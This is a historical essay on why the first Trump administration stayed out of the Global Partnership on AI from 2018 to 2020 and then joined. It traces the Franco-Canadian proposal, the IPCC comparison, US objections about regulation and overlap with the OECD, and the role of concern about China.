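# The First Trump Administration and the Global Partnership on AI, 2018–2020

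## What France and Canada proposed

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body for expert work on responsible artificial intelligence. France and Canada proposed it in June 2018, and fifteen founding members, including the United States, launched it on 15 June 2020. For most of those two years, the administration of President Donald Trump stayed out. American officials worried that the body would slow the development of AI and repeat work under way elsewhere. The administration agreed to join on 28 May 2020. Until then it had been the "lone holdout" among the leaders of the G7, according to *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, an Associated Press story carried by The Public's Radio.

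The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. The presidency rotates each year, and the country holding it largely sets the agenda. Canada held it in 2018 and France in 2019, while the two were recruiting members for the partnership. The United States, the only G7 country refusing to join the partnership, took over the presidency in 2020.

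The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, gathers data and drafts policy guidance for its mostly rich member countries. Its guidance includes the non-binding OECD AI Principles of May 2019, which the United States supported. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led American policy on GPAI. Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the administration when it joined GPAI, was then US Chief Technology Officer, a post within OSTP. By September 2026 he was the office's director (Axios, 2026).

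### The study group of June 2018

On 7 June 2018, the day before the G7 leaders met at Charlevoix, Quebec, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced their idea for an international group on AI, which did not yet have a name. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the ministers Navdeep Bains and Frédérique Vidal called for an "international study group" of government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent staff. The group was to work independently, analyse scientific, technical and socioeconomic information about AI, and identify the consequences of its use. The ministers gave it no power to make rules or judge any country's policy. They left its scope and governance to a task force, which was due to report by the end of the year. No other government joined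 the statement.

France and Canada argued that AI would soon influence all human activity. It could bring growth, jobs and more competitive industries, but it would also change everyday life in ways that governments would struggle to foresee. Governments therefore needed to anticipate these effects and coordinate, and a shared body of research would enable them to do so. Bains and Vidal argued that paying early attention to the effects on citizens would help promote AI by building trust. The two governments wanted companies and scientists in the group for their expertise. They also wanted AI to be "human-centric" and grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth, and they repeated this wording with small changes for the next two years.

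Little of this was controversial within the G7. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts 24 commitments on AI that the leaders made at Charlevoix, and describes Trump as "fully on board". That somewhat overstates his support, since he withdrew his endorsement of the summit's main communiqué within hours, after a quarrel with Trudeau over tariffs. Twenty-three of the commitments come from a joint vision for the future of AI, in which the leaders promised to promote human-centric AI and encourage voluntary codes of conduct. None of the 23 mentions the study group, and American agreement to the language did not extend to the institution.

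### The IPCC as a model

On 12 November 2018, Macron told the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations discussion meeting, that France would use its G7 presidency to create an equivalent of the IPCC for artificial intelligence (Macron, 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). This is the best-known comparison made for the project.

Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It assesses published research and does none of its own. Member governments first agree on the outline of a report. Governments and observer organisations then nominate scientists, and those selected review the literature without pay. Outside experts comment on the drafts, followed by governments. Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present to keep it faithful to the underlying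 chapters. The procedure is slow, but a government cannot easily disown a finding it has approved. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and governments negotiate over emissions elsewhere.

An AI panel on this model would have had no authority over any country's laws. It would have influenced governments indirectly, because once they agree on the evidence, doing nothing about it becomes harder to defend. Whether that is a merit or a danger depends on what one expects the evidence to support. The climate comparison was also awkward to make to the US government, since Trump had announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

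Macron's version was broader than the original, drawing on the OECD for innovation and on UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, for ethics. Macron held that there could be no genuine IPCC for AI without ethical reflection. That requirement weakens the comparison with the IPCC, because experts cannot assess what fairness demands of an algorithm in the way they can assess how much the planet has warmed. A panel that considers what fairness demands is closer to recommending than to reporting. UNESCO was also a difficult partner because the United States was due to leave it at the end of that year.

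Most of the same speech was about regulating the Internet. Macron praised Europe's data protection law, wanted large platforms to be liable for hateful content, and described a path between a "Californian" Internet under private companies and a Chinese one under the state. He introduced the AI panel separately near the end, as a matter of investment and cooperation, but an American official reading the speech would have reached it after many paragraphs on why more regulation was necessary.

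In the October 2019 CNRS Le Journal article *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, Malik Ghallab, a French roboticist who helped to organise the project, said that the IPCC had inspired GPAI but that GPAI would probably work differently. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly did not create a global scientific panel on AI until August 2025.

### The mandate of December 2018

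On 6 December 2018, at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal, Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, announced a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Under the mandate, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published, IPAI would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members", set up working groups, and track the AI work of the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations to find gaps and improve coordination. It would look at science and technology, economic change, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. Possible themes included access to data, the future of work, and "Governance, Laws and Justice".

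Much of what France and Canada proposed was modest, since members would choose the questions and the answers would be reports. But the two governments also wrote that IPAI would conduct analysis "in order to guide AI policy development", and "guide" can mean either inform or direct. The IPCC settles this point by saying that it does not prescribe policy, but IPAI's mandate has no such statement. "Coordination" is also ambiguous, since governments can coordinate by exchanging papers or by aligning their rules.

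The Prime Minister of Canada noted at the time that officials from the G7 countries attended the conference. *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (McIntyre, 2018) reports that Mahjoubi said some members of the G7 and the European Union had shown interest, but it does not name them.

### The Paris drafts of May 2019

On 16 May 2019, the day after the G7's digital ministers met in Paris, Bains and Cédric O, Mahjoubi's successor, announced that IPAI would formally launch at the Biarritz summit in August. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the two governments said that Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest.

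The United States is not on the list, although the G7's *Chair's Summary*, issued by the French chair, counts it among the participating members. The summary names the same seven interested parties. France and Canada were sponsors and four other G7 countries had expressed interest, so the United States was the only G7 country that had done neither. An expression of interest commits a government to very little, however, and France and Canada promised the four only further discussion of the panel's design. O said that France had been working to bring in other countries, "especially within the G7".

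Two drafts came with the announcement. The first, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is an organisational plan. A yearly high-level meeting would set the direction. A steering committee would meet two or three times a year to oversee the panel, and an independent secretariat would handle administration. Experts would meet in a yearly plenary to carry out the work plan and produce a report. Working groups under the plenary would cover subjects such as governance, innovation and development. The steering committee would include industry, scientists and civil society as well as states, an important departure from the IPCC, where only governments are members.

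One sentence of the plan goes further than anything in the mandate: participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" whatever the panel observed and concluded. Promising to "advance" the panel's conclusions would commit them to act on findings that nobody had yet written. This is the strongest support in any of these documents for the fear that the panel would steer national policy. It is weakened by the page's label, "draft for discussion", and by the fact that France and Canada attached no penalty, deadline or reporting duty to the promise. They also did not propose that IPAI set standards, meaning technical or conduct rules that companies or governments are expected to follow.

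The second draft, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), listed ten values to which participants would commit themselves. Some of them, innovation, growth, the rule of law and the free market, could have come from the White House. Others were closer to a legislative programme. Participants would foster transparency in AI systems' decisions and increase accountability through data protection and "robust privacy and ethical frameworks". They would also align their efforts with the United Nations' development goals for 2030. The commitment covered each participant's own development and use of AI, and so reached into domestic affairs. France and Canada accepted that the values might conflict and left each participant to set its own priorities, with a review of the whole arrangement within three years.

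The French government's version of the press release, *Canada and France work with international community to support the responsible use* (2019), lists the governance of AI among the topics for working groups, but the Canadian version does not. This omission is weak evidence of disagreement, because Canada's organisational plan of the same date gives governance as its first example of a working group.

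### Biarritz and the new name

The partnership was not launched at the Biarritz summit. On 26 August 2019 the G7 leaders, together with those of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa, adopted the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). They addressed the proposal only in its eighth paragraph, where they "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, identified as a Canadian and French proposal, alongside other, unnamed initiatives. In the next sentence they "welcome" the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI. In diplomatic drafting, "acknowledge" records that something exists without expressing the approval that "welcome" does.

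The leaders were more supportive of the proposed work than of the body that would do it. They agreed to keep exploring ways to share multidisciplinary research results on AI and to bring international initiatives together, which matches almost word for word the job France and Canada had given the study group and then the panel. They also acknowledged a need to "support and guide the responsible development of AI". Their text did not mention guiding AI policy or advancing a panel's conclusions. Byrd (2020), in *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*, writes that Trudeau and Macron established GPAI that day, but the leaders' text does not support a claim that strong.

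The new name appeared between the May drafts and this text. The Government of Canada confirmed in an announcement that September that GPAI was the international panel under a new name. Unlike "panel", "partnership" does not recall the IPCC, and it suggests joint projects rather than findings. The change would have made the proposal more acceptable to a reluctant government, though this is an inference from the wording and timing.

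### Centres of expertise and a secretariat

GPAI had not yet launched, but its sponsors began setting up the bodies that would support it. On 6 September 2019 Canada and Quebec announced a centre of expertise in Montreal to support GPAI's work. Byrd records that the federal government promised C$10 million over five years and Quebec another C$5 million. Macron completed the design on 30 October at a forum in Paris attended by some 450 participants from 24 countries. GPAI would have a second centre in Paris, under the French computer science institute Inria, and a secretariat at the OECD.

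By then, Macron was making a sharper argument for GPAI. It would involve researchers and responsible technology companies, and was meant to foster debate and possibly consensus. But he said governments could not leave AI to private players or to "some governments that don't share our common values", according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). The Trump administration preferred to let companies lead, so it was unlikely to welcome his warning about private players, though his warning about other governments was closer to its own concerns about China.

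Placing the secretariat at the OECD tied GPAI to an organisation that the United States belonged to and had just worked with on AI. This arrangement may not have removed every worry about steering. Andrew Wyckoff, who directed the OECD's science and technology work, told Science|Business that the organisation hoped eventually to monitor how individual countries handled AI and when they departed from international guidelines. He was describing the OECD's database of AI policies, which was separate from GPAI.

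In the autumn of 2019 the United States was alone in opposing the body, but accounts differ on which of its six supposed backers were negotiating. Ghallab told CNRS Le Journal that representatives of the G7 countries were working out the arrangements with other partners. A few weeks later Science|Business found that the talks had mainly involved French and Canadian officials. Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, said that Japan was not taking part yet because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment", and pointed to UNESCO as another possible forum.

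The final plan kept most of the panel's structure, with a council that included ministers, a steering committee, a yearly plenary of experts and working groups. Its purpose was more practical. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, the founders promised in 2020 to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. The working groups would cover responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, but the plan dropped governance as a general heading. The 2019 draft had its own list of values, whereas members now committed themselves to those in the OECD AI Principles. *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, the launch announcement reposted by the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, said that GPAI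 would guide the responsible development and use of AI, whereas the 2018 mandate had referred to guiding AI policy.

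## Why the administration objected, and the replies

American opposition became visible before any official explained it. The first sign came in May 2019, when France and Canada listed the governments interested in IPAI and left out the United States. None of the three governments gave a reason. According to the G7 chair's summary, France planned to continue discussing the panel "in the Sherpa track", the private negotiations among the leaders' personal representatives. The leaders' lukewarm sentence on the partnership followed at Biarritz in August. In the French version, which is slightly cooler, they only "take note" of it.

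By January 2020 at the latest, Lynne Parker, the deputy US Chief Technology Officer, was publicly giving reasons for the administration's objection. *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, 2020), a Wired article, quoted her. Cédric O, the French digital minister, had raised GPAI's future with Kratsios in Washington the month before, and told Wired that there was "a common consensus but for one country".

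Parker's comments are the best evidence of the administration's objections, because she was talking about GPAI itself while the United States was still outside it. Most other accounts date from late May 2020, when the administration had already decided to join and had reason to describe its earlier worries as resolved.

### Too much regulation

Parker said that the group "could be too heavy-handed", and that it would be unethical to hold back AI so much that people did not want to use it. The Associated Press story on the American decision to join, as carried by WIC News, similarly reports that the administration argued too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation. An article in a May 2020 mailing from Rijksoverheid, the Dutch central government, describes an early American concern that GPAI would set "rigid standards or regulation".

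The obvious reply is that GPAI's advice would bind nobody. Wired pointed out that governments would have no legal duty to follow it and that GPAI could not regulate companies. This fully answers the objection in law, but advice can have effects without legal force. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, notes that the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, also non-binding, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (Delcker, 2019) gives a more direct example. In April 2019 the London Metal Exchange, a private exchange, announced that by the end of 2022 it would allow trade only in goods that complied with the OECD's voluntary guidelines on mineral supply chains.

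It was therefore reasonable to expect that GPAI might influence national rules. But both examples come from the OECD, which the administration liked working with, so influence alone cannot explain the objection to GPAI. American officials must also have expected GPAI to push for restriction.

### Light-touch regulation

That expectation fits the administration's general preference for light-touch regulation, meaning few and flexible rules, and none before someone has shown harm. Kratsios argued for this approach repeatedly between May 2019 and January 2020, most fully in a speech at the OECD in Paris on the eve of its adoption of the AI Principles. In the copy of the speech kept by LittleSis, a database of political and business connections, he argued that governments should base AI policy on evidence of its effects, and that many of the harms people feared had not happened. He said the only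 way to gather that evidence was "to allow innovation in the first place", and that rushing to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations" would prevent some technologies from getting started and hand America's lead to authoritarian governments.

In this argument, Kratsios addressed only the danger of regulating too early. Andrew Wyckoff of the OECD told Science|Business that autumn that governments stifle useful technology if they regulate too early, but may find it too established to change if they wait too long. Some of the harms were also not speculative in 2019, since Delcker reported at the time that most advanced AI systems were prone to reproduce existing biases and discriminate against minorities.

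Even if the argument is right, it does not rule out an expert panel. Kratsios wanted policy based on "facts and clear evidence" and praised the OECD's fact-finding, and France and Canada were offering to assess evidence. The argument counts against the panel only if the panel was likely to recommend regulation whatever it found. Macron's speech of November 2018 and the draft promise to "advance" the panel's conclusions gave some reason to think so, but Kratsios did not make that case in Paris. He had come to the city for the G7 meetings a week earlier and praised their "robust and enthusiastic conversations" about AI, but he did not mention the panel.

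Kratsios did not mention GPAI on 10 September 2019 either, two weeks after the Biarritz summit. In *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum*, Kratsios (2019) announced that the government planned to spend nearly $1 billion on AI research outside defence, and described the American AI Initiative, which Trump had launched by executive order that February. One of its aims was to remove barriers to innovation, and officials were writing guidance on how federal agencies should approach private companies' use of AI. Another was to promote "an international environment supportive of American AI innovation", and his one example was the OECD AI Principles. The omission suggests GPAI had no place in the administration's international plans, though he had little occasion to discuss it in a speech about the American research budget.

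Kratsios used his strongest language at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 7 November. According to MeriTalk (2019), he said that the United States did not need "preemptive, overly-burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations" to stay true to its values. Neither MeriTalk nor The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks* reports that he mentioned GPAI. He was describing a kind of regulation, so quoting "innovation-killing" as his verdict on GPAI would be a mistake.

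On 7 January 2020, the day after Parker's comments appeared, Kratsios published an article on Bloomberg's website announcing regulatory principles for AI in the private sector. The opening paragraphs, which the White House republished as *AI That Reflects American Values* (2020), do not mention GPAI. The principles were mainly a restraint on the government's own regulators. *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI* (Knight, 2020) reported that they called for as little government interference as possible and might deter regulation. An international body that recommended more rules would have made this policy harder to defend at home, which may be why Parker's complaint about GPAI and Kratsios's general case against regulation are so similar.

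### The OECD AI Principles

The administration endorsed the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD's 36 member countries and six others adopted on 22 May 2019 (OECD, 2019). The principles call for AI that supports inclusive growth, respects human rights and democratic values, and is transparent and safe, with developers and operators accountable for how it works. France and Canada had put most of this into their draft declaration for IPAI six days earlier, so the shared values cannot explain why the United States endorsed the OECD principles but stayed away from the declaration.

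Alexander (2019), a senior official at the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gave the official reasons for working through the OECD in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*. She wrote that the OECD's members shared democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and that the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda" there. Delcker adds a defensive motive. The EU's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), looked likely to become a global standard, and alarmed American officials reportedly stepped up their work on the OECD text in response. If so, they helped write international guidelines because they expected someone to write them anyway.

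The text also suited them because it leaves open whether AI needs binding rules. Anne Carblanc, who oversaw the drafting at the OECD, told Delcker that it was "completely premature to know whether and what to regulate". Kratsios praised the text's call for "flexible, light touch policy environments". The business lobby USCIB (2019), whose members had sat on the expert group that scoped the principles, stressed that they were "not prescriptive". Fortune (2019) called them "mostly fluffy stuff", but thought it better for the United States to join such agreements than not, and credited Kratsios's influence.

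Still, endorsement carried some obligations. Carblanc said that governments were making a "political commitment" to put the principles into practice, and that her group would monitor and review the process. The administration thus accepted some international scrutiny of its AI policy. It did not support every voluntary agreement, however. A week earlier, the United States had declined to endorse the Christchurch Call, a voluntary pledge by governments and online platforms to act against terrorist content, which Macron and Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister of New Zealand, launched in Paris.

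The administration was willing to sign a finished text that its own officials had helped write and that left decisions about regulation to each country. But joining IPAI meant committing to a permanent body, designed by two other governments, before knowing what that body's experts would conclude.

### Conflict with the OECD

Once the principles existed, American officials could also object that GPAI was unnecessary. Parker said that it would probably duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that more than 40 countries had endorsed. Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reports that the United States had refused to join partly out of a stronger concern, that GPAI would conflict with the OECD's framework. This concern is stronger because conflicting guidance would let each government follow whichever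 set it preferred, while duplication would waste money and officials' time.

Both worries had some basis. Under the May 2019 plans, the same governments could have committed themselves to both the OECD's principles and IPAI's ten values, which included bridging digital divides and aligning AI work with the United Nations' development goals. Duplication was also possible, because the OECD was building a database of AI policy, for which it had surveyed 45 countries, and IPAI's mandate included tracking other organisations' work. Science|Business counted more than 90 organisations that had already proposed ethical principles for AI.

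France and Canada replied that the OECD would partly support GPAI and that they had designed it to complement the OECD's other AI programmes. Macron had announced the OECD secretariat in October, more than two months before Parker's comments were published, so it had evidently not satisfied her. The founders addressed the conflict over values more directly by adopting the OECD AI Principles as GPAI's own. Duplication was harder to rule out, because a shared secretariat saves work only if the members also agree on who does what.

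Parker's two complaints, that GPAI would be too restrictive and that it would repeat the OECD's work, are hard to reconcile. She said that the OECD's principles were not too restrictive, so a body that repeated the OECD's work would not be either. The complaints are consistent only if GPAI was going to cover the same subjects and reach different conclusions, which is close to the conflict that Bloomberg describes. On that reading, the administration wanted to keep international work on AI in an organisation where it already had influence.

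### American technology companies

TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reports that White House officials feared GPAI would damage American technology firms. It names no official and quotes O's interview with Wired, in which O expressed sympathy with American concerns that the project might slow US technology companies. TNW's report probably retells Wired's and should not count as separate evidence.

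Even so, the fear is plausible, and it helps explain why Washington worried more than Ottawa or Paris. Kratsios said in his September speech that the United States had roughly 2,000 AI companies, more than double the number in any other country, and 17 of the world's 32 AI start-ups worth over $1 billion. Any general restraint on the industry would affect American firms most.

Kay Mathiesen, who studies computer ethics at Northeastern University in Boston, told the Associated Press that staying out would not protect American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, which operate worldwide and might have to follow any regulations the rest of the G7 developed. The other six members were going ahead. A spokesperson for Canada's innovation department told Wired in January that they were holding biweekly meetings with several other interested countries and hoped to launch the partnership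 in "early 2020".

Mathiesen's point is strong on regulation. In February 2020 the EU published plans to classify some uses of AI in health care, policing and transport as "high risk" and potentially subject them to strict rules, according to Digital Liberty, an advocacy site critical of such regulation. American companies selling in Europe would have to comply. But the plans were the EU's, and GPAI could neither adopt nor block them. Membership would help American firms only if governments drew on GPAI's advice when they wrote their laws and American experts could shape that advice. Membership might also hurt those firms, because American backing would make the advice more persuasive to foreign regulators. Mathiesen was commenting on a decision the administration had already made, so her argument cannot have contributed to it.

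### Facts and trade-offs

The best argument against the panel came from outside the government, more than a year before Parker's comments. In December 2018, during the week of the Montreal conference, Eline Chivot argued in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI” Will Only Set Back Global* that the IPCC was the wrong model. She was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that hosted Kratsios the following September. The IPCC's method may suit climate research, she wrote, because in that field "there is an objective truth". The disputes about AI concern ethics, and how much economic disruption a country will accept in exchange for technological progress. A panel of experts cannot settle these questions or change which trade-offs countries will accept.

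Chivot also thought the panel would distract from more useful work. The EU already had an expert group on AI ethics and a declaration of cooperation among its members, and the United Nations had a centre on AI and robotics. She wanted France to press for more investment and for changes to the GDPR, which she thought made it hard for companies to develop and use AI. She thought the G7 could do more by encouraging laboratories to work together, as Britain's Alan Turing Institute and France's DATAIA had agreed to do. She expected the panel to produce more meetings and debate, whereas Parker predicted that it would be heavy-handed.

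Her distinction is sound, but it does not separate climate from AI as neatly as she suggests. AI raises factual questions, such as how much more often a face recognition system misidentifies one group than another, or whether automation has reduced employment in a given trade. It also raises policy questions, such as whether the police should use the system or the state should compensate the workers. Climate policy has the same mixture, and the IPCC leaves the choices to governments. An AI panel could have done the same, and several of IPAI's proposed themes, such as the future of work, include many factual questions.

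Chivot's criticism is stronger against the panel Macron described, which was to include ethical reflection as an essential part. If experts from different countries disagree about privacy because they value it differently, more evidence will not resolve the disagreement, and a consensus report will either be vague or conceal a political choice. She was right to doubt that part of the plan, but her argument gives much less reason to reject a panel that kept to the evidence.

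Most governments have since accepted that there is enough evidence for such a panel to assess. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to its new scientific panel on AI, which will report every year (Desmarais 2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The idea has wide support, but whether Chivot was wrong about its usefulness can be judged only from the panel's reports.

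### China

O's main reply to the Americans was about China, a subject on which Kratsios was becoming steadily more outspoken. In Paris in May 2019, Kratsios had warned of "authoritarian governments" without naming any. In September he named China as a competitor that was "working to catch up", and said separately that authoritarian nations used AI to watch their people and limit free speech. In Lisbon in November, he accused the Chinese government of having "built an advanced authoritarian state by twisting technology". The Hill reports that he also accused the Chinese telecoms company Huawei of espionage and complained that other countries were still considering Chinese suppliers for 5G networks and AI. In the January article he wrote of "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere".

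O shared the concern but drew a different conclusion. He told Wired that countries which did not want a Chinese model, with AI used to control the population, needed "to set up some rules that must be common". According to TNW, he had warned the United States that its refusal would help China export its approach. TNW's account goes further than the words it quotes from O, which do not mention American absence, though he was plainly trying to persuade the one G7 government that had refused.

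O's argument was well chosen, because Kratsios was also calling for the allies to work together. In Lisbon, eight days after Macron had presented the plans for GPAI in Paris, Kratsios said that America could not resist Chinese influence "without Europe and our allies around the world". But Kratsios wanted the allies to stay ahead in technology and keep Chinese suppliers out, whereas O wanted them to agree on limits to their own use of AI. The administration could also answer that the democracies already had a common statement, the OECD AI Principles. MIT Technology Review's *America and its economic allies announce a democratic vision for AI* had contrasted these principles with China's use of face recognition and its surveillance of ethnic groups.

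O's appeal for common rules was also hard to reconcile with the assurance that GPAI would only give advice, since an advisory body could not set the rules he wanted. Its members might still adopt similar laws after reading the same advice, which would make it harder for Chinese-style surveillance to spread in their own countries. O claimed no more than that. But GPAI would then have influenced national regulation, as Parker feared. To win over the administration, France and Canada had to present GPAI as useful against China without suggesting that it would write rules for American companies.

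## Why the United States joined in 2020

The United States took over the G7 presidency at the start of 2020 and was still outside GPAI when Wired published Parker's objections on 6 January. The other six G7 members planned to launch GPAI without the United States within months, but the launch was delayed until June, and by then the Americans had agreed to take part.

### The announcement and the launch

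Michael Kratsios announced the decision on Wednesday 27 May, in an article for the Wall Street Journal and an interview with Bloomberg. He wrote in the article, excerpted in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), that the G7's technology ministers "will agree Thursday to launch" GPAI with other democracies. The science and technology ministers met by video the next day. Kratsios led the meeting with Kelvin Droegemeier, Trump's science adviser and the director of OSTP.

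The meeting was about COVID-19. The ministers made five commitments in the G7 (2020) declaration, and the fourth was to launch GPAI. The others covered joint medical research, open data, high-performance computing, and broadband with the services that depend on it, such as distance learning and telehealth.

Fifteen founding members launched GPAI on 15 June: the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. The *Déclaration commune des membres fondateurs du Partenariat mondial sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2020) notes in its footnotes that the EU was still going through the formal process of joining and that the OECD secretariat was in the last stage of being set up.

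Several news reports nevertheless give 28 May as the launch date. The Associated Press wrote that the partnership "launched Thursday", and Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) describes it as "formally launched on 28 May". The confusion probably comes from the layout of the ministers' declaration, which lists tasks on which they "intend to work collaboratively". One item begins "Launch the Global Partnership on AI", which looks like an announcement when read alone.

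The governments described the launch more carefully. Kratsios had written only of an agreement to launch, and a White House summary of its AI policy later used the same words. The Government of Canada (2020) called 15 June the "official launch", and the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) gives the same date for GPAI's establishment. TNW's date of 2019 is too early, since the G7 leaders had only acknowledged the proposal that year.

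### What the members agreed to

The ministers said GPAI would improve cooperation on AI that reflected their democratic values and helped with global problems, and that its first work would include the response to COVID-19. They credited the idea to the Canadian and French presidencies. They did not mention China, the OECD or any limit on GPAI's powers.

In their joint statement of 15 June, the founders adopted the OECD AI Principles and divided the work between GPAI and the OECD. In the version that the UK government published, GPAI was to do "scientific and technical work" while the OECD provided "international AI policy leadership". GPAI's experts would carry out or assess practical projects to give policymakers better evidence. Their first task was to investigate how AI could help countries respond to the pandemic. In his article, quoted in *Michael Kratsios on G7's Global Partnership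 on Artificial Intelligence* (Edwards, 2020), Kratsios had given the examples of faster drug discovery, better diagnosis and support for telehealth.

This was a narrower job than guiding AI policy, the task France and Canada had set in 2018. The subjects changed too. The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada suggested eight themes, and GPAI began with four working groups. It kept the future of work theme unchanged, combined the two themes on data into one group on data governance, and dropped the theme of governance and law. Innovation and commercialisation was not among the original eight, but the United States did not necessarily add it, because France and Canada had already proposed a working group on innovation by May 2019. The founders also dropped a promise, made in a draft that month, to "advance" whatever the experts concluded.

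The United States obtained changes to GPAI's tasks, but the values and much of the ambition stayed the same, so more of the original plan remained than the American account suggests. The mission was still to "guide" the responsible development of AI. It also kept the phrase "human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation, and economic growth", although the Associated Press reported that the administration had objected to the approach this phrase described. In a November presentation, GPAI (2020) said that cooperation on applied questions would help its participants "shape the global agenda on the responsible adoption of AI".

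The founders' joint statement did not explicitly bar GPAI from setting standards or making policy. That limit appears in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), under which membership creates no legally binding obligations and GPAI concentrates on applying AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". But this text was revised in November 2022, so it cannot prove what the members had agreed in 2020. It also retains part of the IPCC model by giving GPAI the job of assessing "scientific, technical and socio-economic information" on the impacts of AI, which closely follows the IPCC's description of its own role.

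### Kratsios's case against China

Kratsios presented the decision mainly as a response to China. He admitted to Bloomberg that the administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements, but said this one mattered as a check on the Chinese approach to AI. He argued that authoritarian governments were "twisting" the technology to violate rights. As new examples from the pandemic, he cited reports that the Chinese Communist Party was using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the virus, and that software was giving citizens colour codes that determined who could go out and who had to quarantine.

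Kratsios was also worried about technical standards. He told the Associated Press that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. The venue was the UN's International Telecommunication Union. According to FedScoop's *The US joined a global AI partnership for coronavirus recovery*, Kratsios wrote that the United States intended to "push back".

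Kratsios compared GPAI to a 2019 meeting in Prague, where the United States and 31 other countries agreed on security recommendations for 5G networks. These included warnings about suppliers from countries that did not follow international standards on security and data protection, which most observers took to mean the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. He told Bloomberg that both initiatives were meant to limit Chinese companies' expansion abroad.

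The comparison is weak on this point because a government could use the Prague recommendations to decide whose equipment to buy, while GPAI's founders wrote nothing about suppliers, exports or China. A working group on data governance would not stop a Chinese company from selling cameras in a third country. Kratsios's alarm about Chinese standards is also somewhat at odds with his insistence to the Associated Press that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". Such a body could not write rival standards for facial recognition. At most, its members might learn to take the same side when the UN agency discussed such standards.

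His position makes more sense if the administration wanted a coalition and cared less about what the coalition produced. In Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), Andrew Wyckoff, who had by then left the OECD, writes that the United States joined partly to shape the new body and partly to "create a coalition that would isolate China". Global Government Forum had a different explanation, that American officials feared China would gain too much influence inside GPAI. This is probably a misunderstanding, since China was neither a founding member nor among the governments that had expressed interest.

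### Why the decision came in May

Concern about China cannot by itself explain why the United States joined when it did. Kratsios voiced that concern in November 2019, and again in the January article that the White House republished, while the United States was still refusing to join GPAI. Cédric O also warned publicly about Chinese influence, in Wired, nearly five months before TNW concluded in May that Washington had heeded his warning.

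Relations with China got worse in the meantime. On the day Kratsios announced the decision, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said he could no longer certify Hong Kong as politically autonomous. That week, Beijing had demanded that Washington withdraw sanctions on technology companies accused of helping a crackdown in Xinjiang, and each government was blaming the other for the pandemic. The administration's old concern about China may therefore have become urgent enough to outweigh its dislike of new international bodies. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on timing and on what Kratsios chose to emphasise.

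The pandemic fits the date better because it was new. Kratsios drew his examples of surveillance from it, and the ministers had a reason to meet. In their statement on the virus, the G7 leaders had promised to encourage cooperation in science, research and technology, and GPAI could be added to that programme without much argument. A body whose first job was to help with drug discovery also looked less like a regulator. But the administration did not need GPAI to fight the virus. At the same meeting the ministers agreed separately to share research data, and the White House's consortium for high-performance computing began sharing resources with its European counterpart. The pandemic explains the occasion and much of the language, but not why the administration dropped its objections to GPAI.

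Kratsios told the Associated Press that a year of talks and changes to GPAI's scope had led the United States to join. The terms closely address Parker's complaints, and no other explanation fits her stated objections as well. She had feared that GPAI would be heavy-handed, but it would now concentrate on applied projects. The founders also left policy leadership to the OECD, which addressed her fear of duplication.

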